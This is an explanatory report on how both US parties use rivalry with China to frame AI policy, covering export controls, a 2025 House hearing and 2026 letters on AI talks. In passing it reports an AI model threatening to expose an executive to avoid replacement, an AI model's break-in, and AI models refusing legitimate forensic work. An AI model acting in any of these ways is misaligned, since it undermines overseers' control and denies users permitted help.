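# Rivalry with China as a shared frame in US AI politics, and its effect on international AI agreements

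## What is the China race frame, and how did both US parties come to use it?

Republicans and Democrats disagree about much of AI policy, including how far to regulate AI companies and whether states may write their own laws, but they mostly agree on China. Leaders of both parties describe AI as a race against China that the United States has to win. They have used that description to ask for research money, limits on what China can buy, and lighter rules at home. Yet an international agreement on AI would achieve little without China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China as the United States' principal competitor in the field, and limits on American companies alone would leave Chinese ones free to carry on. An agreement would therefore need support from politicians who have spent years telling voters that the United States is in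 a race against China.

The *race frame* is the description of AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. People often confuse it with the fact that the two countries compete, and with the policies that politicians defend by pointing to that competition. Few dispute that they compete. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its 2017 plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). But a race also needs a finishing line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, called American leadership in AI "imperative" and still rejected the idea of a race. They pointed out that machine learning is a bundle of methods with uses ranging from recognising objects in images to generating symphonies, and it is hard to say what a country would have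 to do to win.

The race frame also doesn't imply a particular policy. Officials under President Biden cited the race as a reason to keep American chips away from China, while some of President Trump's have cited it as a reason to sell American technology to as much of the world as possible. Evidence that China is a formidable competitor therefore doesn't establish whether there is anything to win, or which policies would help win it.

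### Chips, fears and kinds of agreement

*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time. For at least a decade, developers have relied on deep learning, a method whose performance improves steadily with more data and computing power (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The computing runs on specialised chips, the best known of which come from the American company Nvidia. "Developing advanced AI systems requires large volumes of advanced chips," said Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024, reprinted by the Boston Global Forum). Developers who cannot get the newest chips can still train large models on older ones, but less efficiently. Governments can try to stop chips from crossing borders because, unlike ideas and software, they are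 physical goods made in a handful of factories.

The usual tool is *export controls*, rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of specified goods to specified countries. Here the goods are mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods. A company must apply for a licence to ship a listed item to a restricted buyer, and for some buyers the bureau refuses by default.

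*AI-risk advocates* are people and groups who campaign for policy against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of their fears concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and *superintelligence*, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the White House has also used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.) The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems that do AI research could help build better systems, which would be better at that research.

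Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race towards such machines could end badly. The United States could lose it, fear of a shift in the balance of power could start a war, or developers in a hurry could build something that nobody can control, and humanity would lose its say over the future and perhaps its existence. *Race dynamics*, in which each side moves faster and takes more risk because it expects the other to do so, make this loss of control more likely, since careful testing takes time. Scholars of international relations call a similar trap the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe.

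The same belief about how powerful AI could become also supports the case for racing. Whoever has superintelligence first might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead. Someone who takes that possibility seriously can conclude either that everyone should slow down or that the United States must get there first.

Governments that want to limit these dangers together can make different levels of commitment. In a *dialogue*, officials hold regular talks without having to promise anything. An *agreement* sets rules, which may or may not be binding. A *treaty* legally binds the United States and needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one, and neither party is close to holding 67 seats. Rules also require *verification*, ways for each country to check that the other is keeping the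 agreement, and AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Some American analysts doubt that rules would restrain Beijing at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a security think tank, argued that regulations, especially those proposed by China, would do little to limit the rivalry and would probably burden the United States more, because China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while evading their obligations.

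### From China's 2017 plan to Biden's export controls

American fears of losing an AI race date from July 2017, when China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It discussed building a first-mover advantage and strengthening national defence. It also acknowledged that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, covered pensions and medical care for an ageing population at length, and promised to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

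In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the experts who translated the plan emphasized different things. Rogier Creemers judged that it was "not a moonshot". It looked to him like a long wish list from central planners concerned mostly with domestic problems, and he warned against treating it as merely a ploy for world domination. Elsa Kania took the ambition at face value and thought China might surpass the United States.

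The fullest account of how Americans then interpreted the plan is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, but the people behind it are not neutral. Much of the article rests on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper critical of the frame by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The article's writer is one of those four, and Hashim is Transformer's editor. The outlet's main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was also involved in the events, as the writer discloses. The article's judgements about motive call for more caution than its dates and sums of money, which can be checked.

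According to Transformer, defence and technology circles reacted at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned in a sponsored magazine article that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cited his remark as typical of growing talk of an AI "arms race". Democrats used the language too. In a 2019 presidential primary debate, Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now".

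By then Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Its 15 members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission finished its work in 2021, and in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They pointed out that most of the world's cutting-edge chips came from a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* added that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in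 microelectronics and coordinate export controls on chipmaking machines with its allies.

The commissioners also wanted Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to set up venues where competitors could discuss AI's effect on crises. After the commission's 2019 interim report, Pascal and Hwang had already complained that its proposals for talks were getting too little attention.

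After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt continued much the same programme through a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Sullivan announced a change of policy at that body's summit in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had kept to a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This went further than the commission's minimum lead of two generations. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) described the rules as a new approach to "technology containment".

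In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified the controls by citing weapons, military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. One official also cited China's aim, set in the 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. A year after Sullivan's speech, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, addressed the same summit. In *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks* (2023), he praised Schmidt's project for its ideas on extending America's military and technological advantages.

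After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a stronger version of the frame spread among Biden's officials, according to Transformer. In this version, AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Two Axios journalists later wrote that in private conversations the president's top aides had presented every move as a way "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". This is the journalists' summary of unattributed conversations, so it is weaker evidence than a policy document. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

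There is little evidence that Beijing was racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's main blueprint for applying AI across its economy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, however, say they want to build AGI. Their companies have less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so their lower spending may reflect limited resources more than a lack of ambition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and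 the other between the superpowers.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the conventional wisdom had been that American companies were safely ahead because they could afford enormous amounts of computing power from Nvidia's chips. R1 was good and, by the company's account, very cheap. On 27 January, US stocks lost over $1 trillion, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. OpenAI said it had found signs that DeepSeek had exploited its work, apparently through *distillation*, training one AI model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities.

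Politicians of both parties used similar language. Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump ally, called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Chuck Schumer (2025), the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence*, a floor speech of 27 January, and warned that "if Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind". The Republican senator Ted Cruz spoke of "a global race".

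They disagreed on how to respond. Schumer saw R1 as a reason to continue the bipartisan AI work he had led in the previous Congress. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it proved the president had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* listed tighter export controls, more federal research money and lighter regulation among the proposed responses. Much of this had been proposed before R1. Its release gave supporters of each proposal a new argument but did little to help anyone choose between them.

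The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan opens with the sentence "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the administration presents it as a roadmap to victory. The administration wants to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI rules and have the government, above all the Defense Department, buy more AI.

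The goal of the race had changed since the Biden years. Some of Biden's aides had feared that China would reach AGI first, but the White House now wrote, on the web page for its *AI Action Plan*, that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction". Officials could keep calling it a race even though the goal was now to win customers. That goal could justify selling abroad some of what the race to AGI had justified withholding.

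### Who promoted the frame, and what they gained

Defence contractors had the most direct interest in the race frame. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. After Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells AI systems to armed forces, warned that either America or its adversaries would own AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that over those years Scale AI won a military contract worth $249 million and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings may not have won these contracts, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy.

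Technology companies used rivalry with China mainly to argue against regulation and antitrust action. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors", and his notes for the hearing, which a photographer captured, said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the argument through later fights over competition and privacy law. In 2021 twelve former defence officials signed a letter opposing antitrust bills on national security grounds. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. The argument did not always work, and in his July 2021 order on competition Biden rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home in order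 to face foreign ones.

OpenAI used the China race frame most broadly. Its comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in support of every request, from data centres to looser copyright rules for training data. Google told the government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global AI competition, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

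Investors stood to gain along with the companies they owned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay on beating China to AGI and later started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

Profit does not easily explain the foundations' part. Open Philanthropy, whose concern is global catastrophe, funded two think tanks, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as well as fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the 2022 chip controls to a few officials who had worked at that centre and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. The foundation gained influence over a policy it thought would make the world safer, and people who feared AI itself helped make the case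 for holding China back.

Many who use the frame clearly believe it, as Transformer's writer, a critic of the frame, concedes. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), also critical, finds "a deep conviction" that AI is a winner-take-all game in the early writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. There are also signs that the frame has been used to seek funding. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. People can believe the frame and also benefit from promoting it, and neither establishes whether China is in fact racing.

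The frame's clearest use against safety rules came in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the China argument was one of several against it. Responsible Statecraft notes that opponents also made ordinary economic arguments about innovation, and that appeals to national security seem to work best in Washington. Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was.

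The campaign then turned to state laws in general. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group with money from Meta, ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". That August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge certain state laws. The summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as laws that hinder American AI "dominance". States that refuse to follow a national framework risk losing federal money, including broadband grants.

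## How far do Republicans and Democrats in Congress agree about China and AI?

Members of Congress from both parties want to keep China from getting advanced chips and to keep Chinese AI out of the federal government. They agree much less about what the government should require of American AI companies. They also divided over diplomacy in September 2026, when most of the members who publicly asked President Trump to seek AI safety rules with Beijing were Democrats.

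### The select committee and the best-known hawks

A *China hawk* is a politician or official who treats China as the main US adversary and favours pressure over accommodation. Many of the hawks who work on AI sit on the House Select Committee on China, which studies America's rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. The committee holds hearings, investigates companies and recommends policies, but it cannot send bills to the House floor, so its members must get their proposals through other committees.

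John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Select Committee on China. He introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips and make companies alert the government when they detect that chips have been diverted. He is also concerned about American firms' use of Chinese AI. The committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes his joint investigation of the issue with another House chairman.

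Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the House Select Committee on China until Ro Khanna of California replaced him. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, often acted together. In May 2025 they asked the Commerce Department to expand the role of the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models for dangers. They argued that the government needed to understand and predict China's progress better, according to the committee's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025). A body founded to study the risks of AI could win Moolenaar's support if its job included monitoring China.

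Senators from both parties support the AI OVERWATCH Act, which aims to keep advanced chips from China's military and surveillance agencies. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill and said the country was in "an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". Three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, cosponsored it, as did two Republicans, including Tom Cotton of Arkansas (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). Cotton also has his own bill to track chips. Banks has raised dangers from AI itself as well. In a June 2026 letter, he urged the administration to consider that AI might learn to improve itself without human help, and to allow for that when testing new models (Bloomberg Government, *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says*, 2026).

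Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, attack Trump for being too soft on China. At a news conference on 23 September 2026, Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Warren wanted Congress to set export policy by law and said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "should be nowhere near the negotiating table", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas. Neither side disputed that the US is in an AI race with China, and each accused the other of losing it.

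### The June 2025 hearing

The select committee's hearing of 25 June 2025 showed both the agreement and its limits. Sixteen members attended, eight from each party. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In the 78-page transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), no member questions whether the United States is in a race.

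Moolenaar opened by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" and the centre of a new Cold War. "This isn't about left or right," he said. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made the argument from decisive strategic advantage more bluntly than any Republican in the room. He wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else.

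Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act that day, which would bar the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi based his case for it on DeepSeek's privacy policy, under which the company stores the information it collects on servers in China. The bill was easy to agree on because it restricted government purchases and placed no requirements on American AI developers.

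Krishnamoorthi was also drafting an AGI Safety Act that would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He wanted no American or Chinese model released until "we know it is safe". He played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an army of machines, to explain the danger. He also told the committee that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", which is a stronger claim than China's published plans support.

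Several Republicans shared the fear of AI itself. Clark had described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to expose him. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find, whereas nobody would hear about it in a Chinese model. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, agreed with Beall that an AI able to build its own successors would cross a critical red line.

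Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the question most relevant to cooperation, which was whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether that could harm the whole world even if the United States had its own systems under control. If so, winning the race would not remove the danger, and Americans would have a reason to care how carefully their rivals develop AI. She had run out of time, so she asked for the answers in writing.

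Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, raised the opposite worry. Safety and speed seemed to him to conflict, and he asked how much getting safety right would hurt the country's chances. Clark saw no trade-off so far. He said people buy cars partly for their airbags and seat belts, and American AI would sell better abroad if customers could trust it. Mahnken thought too much attention to safety would "absolutely" slow development, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. If he was right, American caution would only give China more time, but he offered no evidence. In its 2017 plan, China had promised to keep AI safe and controllable, though that doesn't show what Chinese developers do.

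Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest to asking for an international agreement. He argued that domestic rules would not be enough, because the United States was less worried about its own conduct than about China's. He wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI, and asked Mahnken which rules should be non-negotiable. Mahnken answered that "we are so far from that at this point", and recommended that the United States lead its allies towards a democratic approach. Beall conceded that a narrow dialogue with China might become necessary. None of the Republicans who spoke afterwards took up the idea. Moulton also said the United States had to win the race, because it would be hard to regulate from behind.

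### Three programmes that conflict

Most members at the hearing argued that beating China required policies they already supported. Torres defended tax credits for clean energy, pointing out that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States little more than 50. Tokuda opposed cuts to the federal standards and cybersecurity agencies. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked for job training. Moran wanted the government to "get out of the way" of innovators. Such requests reflect three larger programmes that are hard to pursue together: denying China technology, spreading American technology worldwide, and deregulating AI at home.

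Denying China AI chips has the broadest support. Its backers include Republicans Moolenaar, Cotton and Banks and Democrats Schumer, Warren, Krishnamoorthi and Khanna. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a chip-tracking bill 42 to 0.

The White House is the main promoter of spreading American technology, but some members of Congress support the programme too. In July 2025 Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, praised the Commerce Department for scrapping Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world's countries. The rule "would have helped China win the AI race", he wrote in *Alford Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI* (2025), and he thought repealing it would help American companies sell their technology. Seven other House Republicans signed the letter, according to the list Capitol Releases published. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican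 on the select committee, had praised the repeal at the June hearing for the opposite reason, calling it a return to a more protective posture that would keep American AI out of adversaries' hands.

Some Democrats also worry about losing foreign customers. In June 2026 the administration suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Senators objected in a letter that August (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They argued that allies would hesitate to depend on American models that Washington could switch off, and that cheap Chinese models were ready to replace them. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but this reflects investors' hopes and is weak evidence of what customers did. A stronger example was a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model, because American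 models kept refusing to help with the forensic work.

Denying chips to China conflicts with spreading American technology abroad, because denial depends on the US government being able to track a chip or cut off a buyer, and buyers dislike depending on a supplier with that power. Technology companies wrote in September 2026 that Cotton's bill would reinforce the perception that foreigners cannot trust American products. Clark said at the hearing that the United States could refuse chips to China and still build a global platform if the data centres abroad had enough security to keep rivals out. That is possible in principle, but somebody has to impose and check the security rules, which makes the programme harder to combine with deregulation.

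Deregulation is the most partisan of the three. At the hearing, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws would hold the United States back against China. Even the witnesses most worried about the race gave him only partial support. Mahnken wanted more detail, and later said Congress could make a mistake either by leaving everything to the free market or by regulating too much. Beall and Clark preferred a federal framework, and Clark wanted states to keep the power to act until there was one. Six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from Trump's budget bill.

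Supporters of deregulation have continued to use China as an argument. In June 2026 three House Republicans, Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta, asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI. According to The Washington Times (2026), they relied on reports from two outside groups that many such campaigns, including efforts to block the infrastructure AI needs, originate in China. On that view, opposition to a data centre could become a national security issue.

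Rivalry with China has not ended the argument over AI regulation, either between the parties or among Republicans. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, called Trump's order against state laws "an attempt to kill responsible safety reforms" (Office of Representative Don Beyer, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order*, 2025). More than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked Trump to stop blocking state AI laws, after his administration had reportedly opposed Republican bills in Utah and Florida (Rocco, *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead*, from an advocacy group that favours regulation). By September 2026 John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead (ChinaTechNews, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined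 in*, 2026).

### Does a foreign threat unite the parties?

In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick tested two ways that a foreign threat might bring the parties together and found little support for either. A threat might give politicians information about an adversary that leads both parties to the same response, or it might make people think of themselves as Americans first and partisans second. Myrick looked for the first effect in congressional speeches and the second in opinion polls, then tested both in a survey experiment that emphasised a security threat from China. How people responded to a threat depended largely on the domestic politics of the moment. Many people in Washington nevertheless assume that a dangerous enough rival will unite the parties, as they remember the Soviet Union doing.

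A later experiment by Eddy Yeung and Weifang Xu helps explain how both parties can become tougher on China without coming closer together. The threat made Democrats and Republicans more hawkish in parallel. Suppose, hypothetically, that support for a tough policy rose from 50 to 60 per cent among Democrats and from 65 to 75 per cent among Republicans. A journalist could fairly report a consensus because majorities of both parties would now favour the policy, but the parties would still be 15 points apart.

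Survey experiments are a limited guide to Congress, because reading a short passage about China only weakly reproduces the effect of years of rivalry, and members of Congress answer to party leaders and donors as well as to their own fears. Still, the results fit what Congress has done. Its members have found bills on China that nearly all of them can support, but this agreement has not extended to regulation or diplomacy.

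### The letters of September 2026

Members of Congress had to take specific positions on China and AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. AI was on the agenda, and in the days around the summit several groups wrote to the administration with advice.

| Date | Who wrote | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | Moolenaar (Republican) | A tough line with Xi and tighter limits on technology |
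| 18 September | 29 House Democrats | Sustained AI talks, shared red lines and a crisis channel |
| 23 September | 17 Democratic senators | A formal agreement with verification; consideration of a mutual pause |
| 24 September | Leaders of a bipartisan House caucus and its AI working group | US-China coordination on testing and incident reporting |
| Ahead of the talks | Tokuda, Khanna and 13 others | No concessions on advanced AI chips |

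In a letter to Trump, Moolenaar warned against concessions and called China America's "foremost foreign adversary and greatest external threat". He wanted redoubled efforts to keep American AI and allied chipmaking technology from Beijing. Most of his other demands concerned Iran, Taiwan and detained Americans. The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026) mentions no objection to AI talks themselves, so the letter is evidence that he takes a hard line on technology, but not that he opposes discussing safety.

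The 29 House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the Treasury. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. They argued that the United States and China were vulnerable to the same dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure, and had no reliable way to warn each other. Besides red lines and a crisis channel, they wanted contact between the two countries' AI researchers and efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to third parties (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). These aims were modest, since an emergency channel requires neither country to slow its AI development.

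The 17 senators went further in a letter led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. They asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, and to consider a mutual pause in development. They urged the two governments to discuss technical ways of checking compliance, and pointed to the nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow had reached despite their hostility. The senators noted that China reportedly has testing and registration rules for some AI applications, but were unsure how consistently it applies them. They also asked Congress and AI companies not to wait for Beijing before strengthening safeguards at home, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

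Even these senators supported American leadership in AI. "Protecting American safety and leadership in AI will require international cooperation with many countries," they wrote, in extracts published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They presented cooperation as a way to keep the American lead. Moulton had also linked the two goals, but he presented winning as the way to reach an agreement.

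Tokuda and Khanna's group wrote that giving China the best American chips would "exponentially increase their capacity to dominate the AI race", and that keeping the chips at home and among allies was "an effective way to slow down China's AI progress" (quoted in Maui Now, *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America's AI advantage*, 2026). In 2025, Tokuda had asked what would happen if China lost control of its AI. Slowing China's progress could address that fear as well as help the United States win the AI race.

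### Who wanted both controls and talks

Several Democrats have asked for both chip controls and AI talks. Warren signed Van Hollen's letter requesting talks and appeared beside Schumer to demand chip controls on the same day. Van Hollen and Ben Ray Luján had signed a letter in November 2025 opposing the suspension of export controls (the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*). In the House, Meeks and Gabe Amo opposed chip sales to China in January 2026 (the Office of Representative Gabe Amo's *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Beyer and Brad Schneider wrote a letter in 2025 protesting Trump's plan to take 15 per cent of the revenue from certain chip sales to China (Capitol Releases 2025). All four later signed the House request for talks.

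That makes at least seven members who support both export controls on China and a safety agreement with it. The number may be higher, since news accounts named only some of the signers. The two policies are compatible, because export controls limit what China can obtain, while a safety agreement would limit what both countries do with what they have. American presidents also negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting what it could buy.

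The two demands could still conflict in a negotiation. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks insisted that export controls "should not be bargaining chips" in trade talks (House Select Committee on China Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration*, 2025). If the same rule governed AI talks, American negotiators could not offer China more chips in return for restraint, and would have to rely on China's interest in avoiding the same dangers.

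Most of the Democrats who specialise in China did not sign the House letter requesting talks. Of the eight who attended the 2025 hearing, only Greg Stanton of Arizona signed. Khanna, Tokuda, Krishnamoorthi and Moulton did not, although Moulton had wanted a Geneva-style agreement. This doesn't prove that they opposed talks, since the Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats who organised the letter may have asked their own committee colleagues first.

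Some Republicans support talks with China, but they are fewer and more cautious than the Democrats who do. The clearest example is Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. He and Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, lead the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of House members from both parties. With the caucus's AI working group, they asked Trump for stronger coordination with China on testing and on reporting incidents. They also demanded clear consequences when anyone uses AI to attack American infrastructure, according to the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026).

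Banks, the hawk behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, appears to accept limited talks. In May 2026 he advised the administration against a broad "grand bargain" on AI with China and suggested a narrower range of issues, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks Urges Strong AI Oversight Amid China Competition*. The evidence is slight, since it is one line in a brief summary, but the position fits his interest in AI that improves itself. He could want China's government to know about a danger to both countries while still wanting China to have fewer chips.

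Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised Trump and Xi for working together "in a constructive manner", partly because their countries lead the world in AI. He added that the United States had to keep its lead in the race. The sharpest attacks on the Trump-Xi summit came from Democrats. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reported that Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", and that Jeff Merkley, also of Oregon, criticised Republicans for blocking a resolution against Chinese repression abroad. With a Republican president hosting Xi, a Republican senator defended engagement and Democrats sounded more hawkish, much as one would expect from Myrick's findings.

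Party loyalty had already softened Republican opposition to chip sales to China. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that hawks had mostly avoided challenging Trump's deals. By January 2026, many Republicans were uneasy about the sales in private but still avoided criticising him publicly, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Such loyalty could also help diplomacy. The US and China agreed at the summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Republicans who would have attacked such talks under Biden have a reason to tolerate them under Trump.

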